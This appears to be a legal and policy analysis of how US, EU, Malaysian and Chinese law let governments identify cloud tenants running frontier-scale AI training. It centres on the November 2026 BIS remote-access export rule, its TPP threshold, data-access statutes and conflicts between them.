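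Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Commerce had not finalised the proposal by then and does not appear to have done so since. The 2021 order is still in force, so Commerce could still finish the identity checks, but the part about AI training was meant to carry out the revoked order. The November 2026 rule doesn't revive that part, because it amends the export regulations.

California's SB 1047 would have covered domestic customers too. The legislature passed it in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. If a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill (more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of over $100 million), the cluster's operator would have had to:

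- collect the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, and the times
- keep records of its checks for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down the customer's work promptly

Most of these duties depend on records that providers already have. The second duty is harder to meet, and the bill required providers only to assess the customer's intentions. SB 53, which California passed a year later, places its duties on developers and omits those for cluster operators.

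### The November 2026 rule

US export rules already stopped companies based in China from buying the most advanced AI chips, but those companies could apparently rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as demand in China fell.

The US government's response is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS is still collecting comments.

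A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre that it knows gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. TPP (total processing performance) is the export rules' measure of a chip's capacity, and aggregate TPP is the sum over many chips. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's count of 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

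The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. If a data centre starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule has no exception for foreign data centres run by US companies. The rule also covers foreign-made servers that contain the chips, however small the US share of the servers' value.

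The rule counts capacity at one site or across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities whose network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's chips over several connected sites. It is less clear how the rule applies if the customer rents 500 H100s from each of two unrelated providers and connects them itself, since neither provider would necessarily know about the other.

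The rule covers data centres outside the United States. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia does not seem to need a licence under it, since nobody exports the chips or transfers them within a foreign country. The 2024 proposal would have covered that company, because it applied to foreign customers of US providers.

BIS also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. These reports will show BIS where the chips went, but not which tenants use them.

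### How much is 12 million aggregate TPP?

A chip's TPP is its peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = peak speed (trillions of operations per second) × length of each number (bits)

The calculation uses the speed without sparsity, so for an H100 working in 16-bit numbers:

- 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3 chips

The 8-bit speed of 1,979 gives almost the same result, because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The rule applies above an aggregate TPP of 12 million, so a restricted company with 758 H100s is just under the limit and one with 759 is over it. CustomsMobile's copy of the export regulations likewise defines aggregate TPP as the sum of each chip's TPP. TechCrunch put the figure at about 750 chips.

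At 34 per cent utilisation, 759 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, so they would need more than 12 years to finish a frontier-scale run of 10^26 FLOP. The table compares the trigger with the 90-day run from the earlier example, using Epoch AI's figures for prices, power and the relative speed of the newer GB200 chip.

| | Trigger in the 2026 rule | Run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
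|---|---|---|
| H100s | 759 | 38,000 |
| GB200s | 300 | 15,000 |
| Aggregate TPP | 12 million | 601 million |
| FLOP in 90 days at 34% utilisation | 2 × 10^24 | 10^26 |
| Rent for 90 days | $3.1–3.6 million | $157–182 million |
| Power | 1.1 megawatts | 55 megawatts |

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule was a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced and has now repealed. According to BIS's text, an exception in that rule would have let a supplier's customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s. The old limit capped yearly shipments, while the new one caps the capacity that restricted companies can use, so the comparison is inexact.

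BIS was concerned with more than frontier-scale training. Its explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "training or running" advanced models, and a company can run a large model for many users on far fewer chips than it needed to train the model.

TPP is a speed, so the trigger doesn't depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. A restricted company could rent 700 H100s for three years without reaching it. At 34 per cent utilisation, those chips would perform about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount estimated for GPT-4's training run. The low threshold slows the training of a large model, but it doesn't limit the total compute a customer can use over time.

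Providers may also be unsure which customers' chips to add together. WilmerHale describes the limit as applying to restricted companies' access at a site, which suggests one total for all of them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it in terms of a single company. If ten Chinese customers rent 100 H100s each, the provider needs a licence on the first reading but not on the second. A cautious provider would use the combined total.

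### What a supplier has to know

The licence requirement depends on the supplier's "knowledge", which in the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). The regulations also allow BIS to infer knowledge from a company's wilful avoidance of the facts. A provider therefore gets little protection from choosing not to look closely at a large customer.

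Suppliers must also obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control any of those customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the rule as covering control as well as ownership, so a provider would have to check more than the list of shareholders.

Holland & Knight, WilmerHale and Katten all say that the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if the data centre can't or won't supply this information. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the refusal as a red flag that the supplier has to resolve before it ships. The difference could matter in court, but delivering the chips would be a serious risk either way.

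This gives NVIDIA and the server makers a reason to police cloud providers, which must then question their tenants. If a reseller won't name its customers, the data centre can't answer, which has the same effect as refusing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to this information. Operators will probably add that right to new contracts, which would also help them trace an unreported frontier run through a chain of resellers.

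The companies mostly keep the answers rather than report them to BIS. Suppliers must be able to show BIS what they found, and the export regulations generally require parties to keep their records for five years. The rule requires routine reports on shipments to the five countries and on data centres that use an exemption for recommender systems, but BIS could not learn from either report which tenants hold the most chips.

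### When the provider needs to know what the chips are for

For most customers, a provider can apply the rule if it knows how many chips the customer has and who ultimately owns the customer. It can look into both without seeing the customer's code or data, even if the customer uses confidential computing.

The rule also covers customers that aren't restricted themselves. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that a licence is needed if an unrestricted customer trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company. The provider can't tell from chip-hours and network traffic who a model is for, so it has to rely on what the customer says, correspondence, and public information such as press reports about a partnership.

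The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts, also depends on what the chips are used for. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose and may not generate new content, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese retailer could rent thousands of chips for a genuine recommender system and then move some of them to training a language model. Nobody has shown that a provider could reliably notice such a change by a commercial tenant.

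The Brazilian developer that rents 38,000 H100s from a US provider in Norway shows how differently the rule treats identical runs:

| Tenant in the Norwegian data centre | Does the rule require a licence? | What the provider has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian developer training its own model | No | Who owns the developer |
| The same developer, with an ultimate parent in China | Yes | Who owns the developer |
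| Brazilian-owned developer training a model for a Chinese company | Yes, if the provider knows or has reason to know | Who the model is for |
| Chinese retailer using the chips only for recommendations | No, but the supplier must report the arrangement | What the software does |
| Chinese developer with 700 of the chips and no other restricted tenants | No | How many chips it has |

In the first row, a tenant could complete a 10^26 FLOP run, about 50 times what the trigger would allow a restricted company in the same period, without anyone having to tell the US government. The rule controls particular countries' access to chips, so it would help a government find frontier-scale training only when the developer has a connection to one of those countries.

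BIS could ask for more through conditions on the licences, which it will review case by case. Its January 2026 rule on chip exports to China includes a condition that the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). A similar condition could require a data centre to report any training run above a set size, though again only for restricted customers.

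### The 90-day transition

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". As the rule is worded, applying by that date is not enough, so operators depend on how quickly BIS decides. Data centres that started such a service after publication don't get the 90 days.

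WilmerHale finds two gaps in this arrangement. BIS doesn't say which existing prohibition the licence would lift, and it doesn't define the "significant" computing power that brings a data centre under the transition, though it presumably means the 12 million threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify.

The threatened penalty is the loss of future chips, which would do much more harm to a provider that plans to expand than to one that doesn't. A restricted developer could also finish a 90-day training run before the deadline if it began in mid-November.

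### Does BIS have the authority?

For years BIS told companies that renting out computing power was not an export. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by WilmerHale.

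BIS now says that its rules have restricted some of these rentals since October 2023, when it began requiring a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS reads this phrase as covering a restricted company that buys the chips through someone else, or that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's total compute. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

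The older test and the new one can give different results. Suppose a data centre has 500 H100s and rents 300 to a Chinese company. Those 300 chips are well under 12 million TPP but make up 60 per cent of the site, so on BIS's reading the supplier has needed a licence since 2023. A Chinese company with 40,000 chips in a data centre of 100,000 would fall outside the old test but be far above the new threshold.

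*BIS Buys a New Toaster* objects that the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention computing services, and that BIS is in effect applying the ban retroactively. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". BIS's reading is easier to reconcile with its old advice if the rule regulates the shipment. A company could then need a licence to send chips to Malaysia for a Chinese customer's benefit, even if the later rental is not an export.

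That argument doesn't cover chips already in place. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, the chips haven't moved. BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives this reading some support, because it defines such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. The opposing view is that the data centre is still the user and is only selling a service. This is probably the weakest point in BIS's legal position, and also the one that matters most to cloud providers.

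BIS's critics can also point to its support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access through cloud services. BIS apparently supported the bill because it thought it needed the extra authority. Li, in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, reports that the House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. It had not become law when WilmerHale wrote about the rule in November, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. BIS's support for the bill doesn't settle whether it already has the authority, because an agency can ask Congress to confirm a power that it already has.

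BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about it. Companies may find it hard to contest the rule in court, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS's work under that Act from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies. A data centre might have to argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers, or wait until BIS penalised it.

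### Orders for records held abroad

Export controls tell providers whom they may serve. To get information about a particular tenant, US investigators can use the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Among other services, it covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services", which probably includes renting out AI chips. The Act sets different requirements for different kinds of information:

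| What investigators want | What they need | Examples for an AI tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Basic customer details | Subpoena | Name, address, payment details, dates and type of service |
| Other records about the customer | Court order, based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation | Chip-hours, and probably traffic and power records tied to the tenant |
| Content | In practice, a warrant based on probable cause | Code, training data, saved checkpoints |

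The Act's definition of stored content includes material that a provider's computers create by processing what a customer sent them. Its drafters were thinking of 1980s data-processing bureaus, but a model trained on rented chips seems to fit the definition. Under a warrant, a provider would have to hand over any checkpoint it stored, though it couldn't decrypt the checkpoint if only the tenant had the keys.

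For a long time it was unclear whether the Act reached data stored in other countries. In 2013, US investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. Congress settled the question in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act while the case was before the Supreme Court. A provider must now disclose content and records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

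If the US provider in Norway receives such an order, it can't refuse merely because the servers are in Norway. The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask a court to cancel or change an order for a foreign customer's content if obeying it would risk breaking the law of a country that has a special agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements. If a host state without one bans the disclosure, the provider has to rely on more general legal arguments.

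Export controls can cover providers that the CLOUD Act does not, because they apply based on the chip rather than the company. A US order for records would not normally reach a Norwegian provider with no presence in the United States. The November rule could still apply to that provider if its data centre uses NVIDIA chips, and it could lose its chip supply if it refused to answer questions about its customers.

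The Stored Communications Act also requires investigators to suspect a crime before they can obtain content or detailed records, and no general US law makes it a crime for a foreign developer to train a large model without telling anyone. The November rule changes this for restricted companies, because a wilful breach of export controls is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. If investigators had evidence that a Chinese-owned tenant in Norway was secretly renting 38,000 chips, they could seek its records from the US provider. They would have no such basis for seeking the records of a Brazilian-owned tenant training its own model.

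An order also covers only information the provider has. Investigators can ask the provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90, but they can't use the Act to make it run a classifier or install faster power sensors.

The Act limits voluntary reporting as well. In general, a provider that serves the public may not give a customer's records to a US government body without legal process. The exceptions include the customer's consent and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. To send the government a routine list of its largest tenants, a provider would therefore need either a new law or the tenants' consent, perhaps through a contract clause. The Act is less strict about sharing non-content records with private parties, so it would not by itself stop providers from telling each other about customers who split a training run across providers.

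## What the host state can require, and where laws collide

A US order can reach a provider's records in another country, but only the host state can send an inspector into the building. The host state also approves the construction and can usually get information from the local power company. It could use these powers to find nearly every site on its territory that is large enough for a frontier-scale run, but it would learn much less about who is using each site, or for what.

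| Power | What the host state learns | Would it reveal a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and building permits | Owner, floor area, planned power | No, only a large load |
| Grid connection and monthly metering | Megawatts, and when the site started using them | No, unless the meter is fast enough to record training cycles |
| Yearly energy reports | Energy use of the whole site | No |
| Operating licence, where one exists | Who runs the service | Only if the licence requires records about tenants |
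| Inspection | Number and type of chips | Not without measurements or logs |
| Production order | Records the provider already holds | Network records would suggest one, and training logs would show it |

A planning office can infer from an application for 55 megawatts that the site could hold the 38,000 H100s of the earlier example, but the application would be the same for a site that only serves chatbots. An inspector can identify the chips and work out how much computing the site could do, but the chips look the same whatever they are running.

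Production orders are the most far-reaching power, and they normally require a criminal case. Since August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let a prosecutor in one member state directly order a provider's office in another to hand over data. Prosecutors can ask for a customer's identity in any criminal investigation, but content generally requires an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. No EU rule makes it a crime to train a large model without telling anyone, so a prosecutor would need to suspect another offence, such as fraud.

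### Yearly energy reports

The EU already collects figures from almost every data centre relevant to frontier-scale training. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report each year on any data centre whose installed equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts, a level that about 340 H100s would reach.

Operators report the site's owner, location, installed power, energy and water use, server and storage capacity, and total data traffic in and out. They don't report tenants' names or what the machines were doing. Where customers install their own servers, the operator may collect those customers' figures through an anonymous system.

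Yearly totals also hide the shape of a run. If the 38,000 H100s run for 90 days on a site that is otherwise empty:

- 55 megawatts × 2,160 hours ≈ 119,000 megawatt-hours
- 119,000 megawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 13.6 megawatts

The energy total would be the same as for a steady load of 13.6 megawatts. The installed power would reveal the larger load if the chips stayed all year, but not if they stayed for only 90 days, because operators report a weighted average.

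A site that used a lot of energy but had little internet traffic would be worth asking about, though a chatbot service could produce similar figures, and the report combines the figures for all tenants. The server capacity figure relies on a benchmark that operators can look up by the model of a server's main processor, so it probably gives little information about AI chips.

Operators report by 15 May for the previous calendar year. The figures covering a run from January to March 2027 could therefore arrive in May 2028, more than 13 months after it ended. The Commission and the member state can see each site's figures but must keep them confidential, and the public sees only national and EU totals. A revised draft of the rating scheme, which Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* dates to July 2026, adds a mandatory label that is also about sustainability.

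### The AI Act's notification duty

The EU has a rule about training compute, but it applies to the developer. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the frontier-scale threshold. About 3,800 H100s could reach that total in 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. The EU threshold may change, since the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Obligations under AI Act* describes it as "currently under review".

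According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a model's "provider" must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The AI Act defines the provider as the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The cloud operator is not the provider in this sense and has no role in the procedure. The notice can be due before training ends. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the Commission's AI Office expects developers to estimate a run's compute before they start it, because they have to plan the hardware.

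The duty to notify depends on where the developer sells the model, not where it trains it. It covers a model trained in Texas and sold in Sweden, but apparently not one trained in Sweden and sold only in China. The Act's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure*, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that intends to sell in the EU must therefore notify early, while one that says it hasn't decided can argue for waiting.

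If the Commission learns of a model that nobody reported, it can designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A cloud provider's chip-hour records would be an obvious place to look for such models, but the provider has no duty to send them. Only the Commission can enforce these rules, so a member state that found an unreported model on its territory would have to refer the case to the Commission.

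No EU rule appears to require cloud providers to report their tenants' training runs, and the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would probably not change that. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, describes faster permits for data centres and new standards for clouds that serve the public sector, but mentions no reporting of training. The proposal would let national authorities demand information from cloud providers, inspect their premises and question staff, but only to enforce the new standards. These powers would belong to the state where the provider has its main establishment, which may not be the state where the data centre is located.

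### Malaysia

Malaysia, which the November US rule singles out for licensing, also concentrates its own controls on hardware. In July 2025, its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export US-made high-performance AI chips or move them through the country. The permit doesn't apply to chips that stay in a Malaysian data centre and are used by a foreign tenant, so the ministry learns nothing about the tenant from this rule. Malaysia has also included cloud services in its communications licensing system since 2022, but that system registers the providers. Neither measure appears to make operators report who their tenants are or how many chips those tenants use.

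The November US rule may produce that information anyway. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects companies to need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across their entire customer base. A Malaysian operator that wants more NVIDIA chips will then have a list of its large customers, their owners and their capacity. The operator will have made the list to satisfy a foreign government, but Malaysia could pass a law requiring a copy.

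### Three laws against foreign orders

The Commission estimates in its proposal that three non-EU companies control over 70 per cent of the European cloud market. Foreign governments can therefore also give orders to many providers with data centres in the EU. The EU and China both limit what companies may hand over in response to such orders.

**Article 32 of the EU Data Act** covers non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VII* reproduces the text. When a foreign court or agency orders a provider to hand over such data, the provider has to work through these questions:

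1. Does the order rest on an international agreement, such as a treaty under which states collect evidence for each other? If so, the provider can comply.
2. If not, would complying risk breaking EU or national law, for example by exposing a trade secret? If there is no such risk, Article 32 does not prevent disclosure.
3. If there is a risk, does the foreign legal system require the order to be specific, proportionate and reasoned? Can a court there review the provider's objection and take account of the interests that EU law protects? The provider may comply only if all of this is true.

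The provider must then hand over as little as the order allows. It must tell the customer first, unless the request serves law enforcement and secrecy is necessary. If it is unsure about the third question, it may ask a national authority, and may refuse the order if it gets no answer within a month. It must ask if it thinks the order could affect national security or defence. In that case, it should treat the answer as binding, according to *International governmental access to data*, guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that handles the Data Act.

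It is less clear whether Article 32 covers a provider's own usage records. The Act's scope clause, quoted in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)68*, applies the rules to "any non-personal data" that cloud providers hold in the EU. Luxinnovation's *Policy Watch Data Act* notes that the Act defines data as any digital representation of acts, facts or information, which would include chip-hours and network records. But the European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) describes the aim as protecting data that customers choose to store in the EU. The Act's wording is stronger evidence than a summary of its aim, so usage records are probably covered. A provider could still disclose them if doing so broke no other law, and a tenant's name is much less likely to be a trade secret than months of traffic records.

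The bigger limit on Article 32 is that it covers only data held in the EU, and the Commission says that it doesn't restrict transfers between or inside businesses. US providers often send billing records to their head offices as a matter of routine, and an order for the US copy would then fall outside the article. A provider that moved records there just to get around Article 32 would find that harder to defend, because the article also requires providers to take measures to prevent unlawful access.

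Under **Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)**, foreign orders for personal data are enforceable in the EU only if they rest on an international agreement, though a provider may still be able to transfer the data on other legal grounds. Personal data includes the names, email addresses and login records of the tenant's engineers, and any information about people in the training data. A company's name and its total chip-hours are not covered, because the GDPR protects people.

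Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The law defines data as any record of information, which includes both invoices and training logs. The article doesn't cover data stored elsewhere, so it would apply to a tenant's copy of a bill in Beijing but not to the provider's copy in Europe. The Chinese term for law enforcement also covers administrative regulators, so answering a request from the European Commission might need approval too.

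| Law | Usage records | Content | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Act, Article 32 | Probably covered if held in the EU | Covered if held in the EU | Not covered |
| GDPR, Article 48 | Only records that identify a person | Only the personal data in it | Covered |
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Copies stored in China | Copies stored in China | Copies stored in China |

### A Chinese tenant in Sweden

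Suppose a developer headquartered in China rents 38,000 H100s in a Swedish data centre from a US provider for 90 days. The November rule requires a licence for this, and nobody has obtained one. The United States and Sweden want to know who the tenant is, how many chip-hours it used and whether it trained a model.

The United States can subpoena a tenant's identity from the provider's head office. Article 32 would rarely matter, because the head office will have its own record of the tenant's name and a company's name is seldom secret. The GDPR protects the names of individual employees, but investigators may not need them.

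Neither EU article restricts Sweden, since both concern only countries outside the EU. But Sweden needs a power in its own law to ask the question, and the AI Act doesn't provide one. The Data Act lets public bodies request data from companies in cases of exceptional need, such as a public emergency, but an unreported training run would not normally qualify. Swedish prosecutors could get the name if they were investigating a crime.

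US investigators could probably get a court order for chip-hour records, because nobody obtained a licence. If the records exist only in Sweden, the provider has to go through the Article 32 questions. The specific facts in the US court order would help with the third question. It is less certain that the court could give proper weight to EU interests, because the CLOUD Act's procedure for conflicts with foreign law doesn't cover chip-hours.

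As with the tenant's name, Sweden can require the chip-hour figures if it has a legal basis, and the provider's Swedish staff could produce them.

A cloud provider's network and power records can support an inference that a tenant trained something. If the provider kept them, governments can get them on roughly the same terms as chip-hour records. But they are more detailed and therefore more likely to be trade secrets, so Article 32 would be a bigger obstacle if the United States sought them.

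Training logs and checkpoints would be much better proof, but they are the tenant's content. US investigators need a warrant for copies on the provider's storage. The files are very likely to contain trade secrets, so the provider would face a serious conflict between the warrant and Article 32. Investigators can avoid this conflict by using the mutual legal assistance agreement between the United States and the EU, under which Sweden would collect the evidence on the United States' behalf. If the tenant encrypted the files with its own keys, neither the warrant nor the agreement would produce anything readable.

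US law in turn restricts what Sweden can obtain from US providers. The Stored Communications Act bars providers that serve the public from giving customers' content to a foreign government, unless an exception applies or that government has an agreement with the United States. How far this applies to a disk in Sweden is debatable, but a US provider may well refuse to hand over the contents. Swedish police could seize the disk in a criminal case, but otherwise Sweden might have to ask the United States for help getting a file stored in Sweden.

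Neither government can obtain the tenant's own logs in China unless China approves. The European Commission has some leverage, but only if the developer wants to sell the model in the EU.

| What the government wants | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's name and owner | Yes, from the provider's head office | Yes, if Swedish law provides a power to ask |
| Chip-hours | Yes, from head office; Article 32 applies to records kept only in Sweden | Yes, on the same condition |
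| Network and power records | As for chip-hours, with a stronger trade-secret objection | Yes, on the same condition |
| Logs and checkpoints on the provider's storage | Through the treaty, or under a warrant that passes Article 32 | By seizure in a criminal case; the provider may refuse to hand them over |
| Logs stored in China | Not without Chinese approval | Not without Chinese approval |

The tenant's consent would remove most of these obstacles, including the US limits on disclosure. It would also leave the tenant little basis for a trade-secret claim against the provider. Only the Chinese restriction would remain, and it wouldn't affect files in Sweden. A government that wants proof of training should therefore require tenants to agree to disclosure before the run starts, through the provider's contract or as a condition of a licence.

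The Commission's proposal could create a new conflict for some providers. Under the second of its four assurance levels, as Inside Global Tech describes it, a US-controlled cloud that serves certain sensitive public services in the EU would have to avoid exposure to foreign trade controls. It is hard to see how a US provider could do this while the November rule requires it to check who owns its customers. The proposal would not directly affect the Chinese tenant, which isn't a public service.

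### Could the host state have known?

In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. The court refused to assume that Albania knew about the mines just because it controlled the waters. But it accepted indirect evidence, and concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

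A data centre differs from a minefield in two ways. No general rule of international law forbids training a large model, so a host state would be responsible only if a treaty created the duty. Visible activity at a data centre is also weaker evidence that the state knows what is happening there. Sweden would certainly know about a 55-megawatt site, but it could have every permit, meter reading and energy report without learning that a Chinese developer was training a model there.

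If a treaty held states responsible only for training runs they knew about, a host state's safest policy would be never to ask. Host states also have a commercial reason not to ask, because tough questions could send customers elsewhere. The European Commission, for example, wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. If a treaty instead made host states responsible for every run on their soil, they would be answerable for facts that only the tenant can prove, and some might demand access to all customers' content.

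A fairer test would be what the host state could have found out with ordinary effort. The provider has the name and chip-hours of every very large tenant, and a national law could require it to report them without inspecting any code. A host state that never collected this information could reasonably be held responsible for missing a 38,000-chip run at a single site. A host state would have a good defence if the tenant had trained half the model in Canada, or if the provider had lied when asked.

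A treaty could also hold governments to the wilful-avoidance test in US export rules, but it would first have to set the size at which a host must ask about a tenant.
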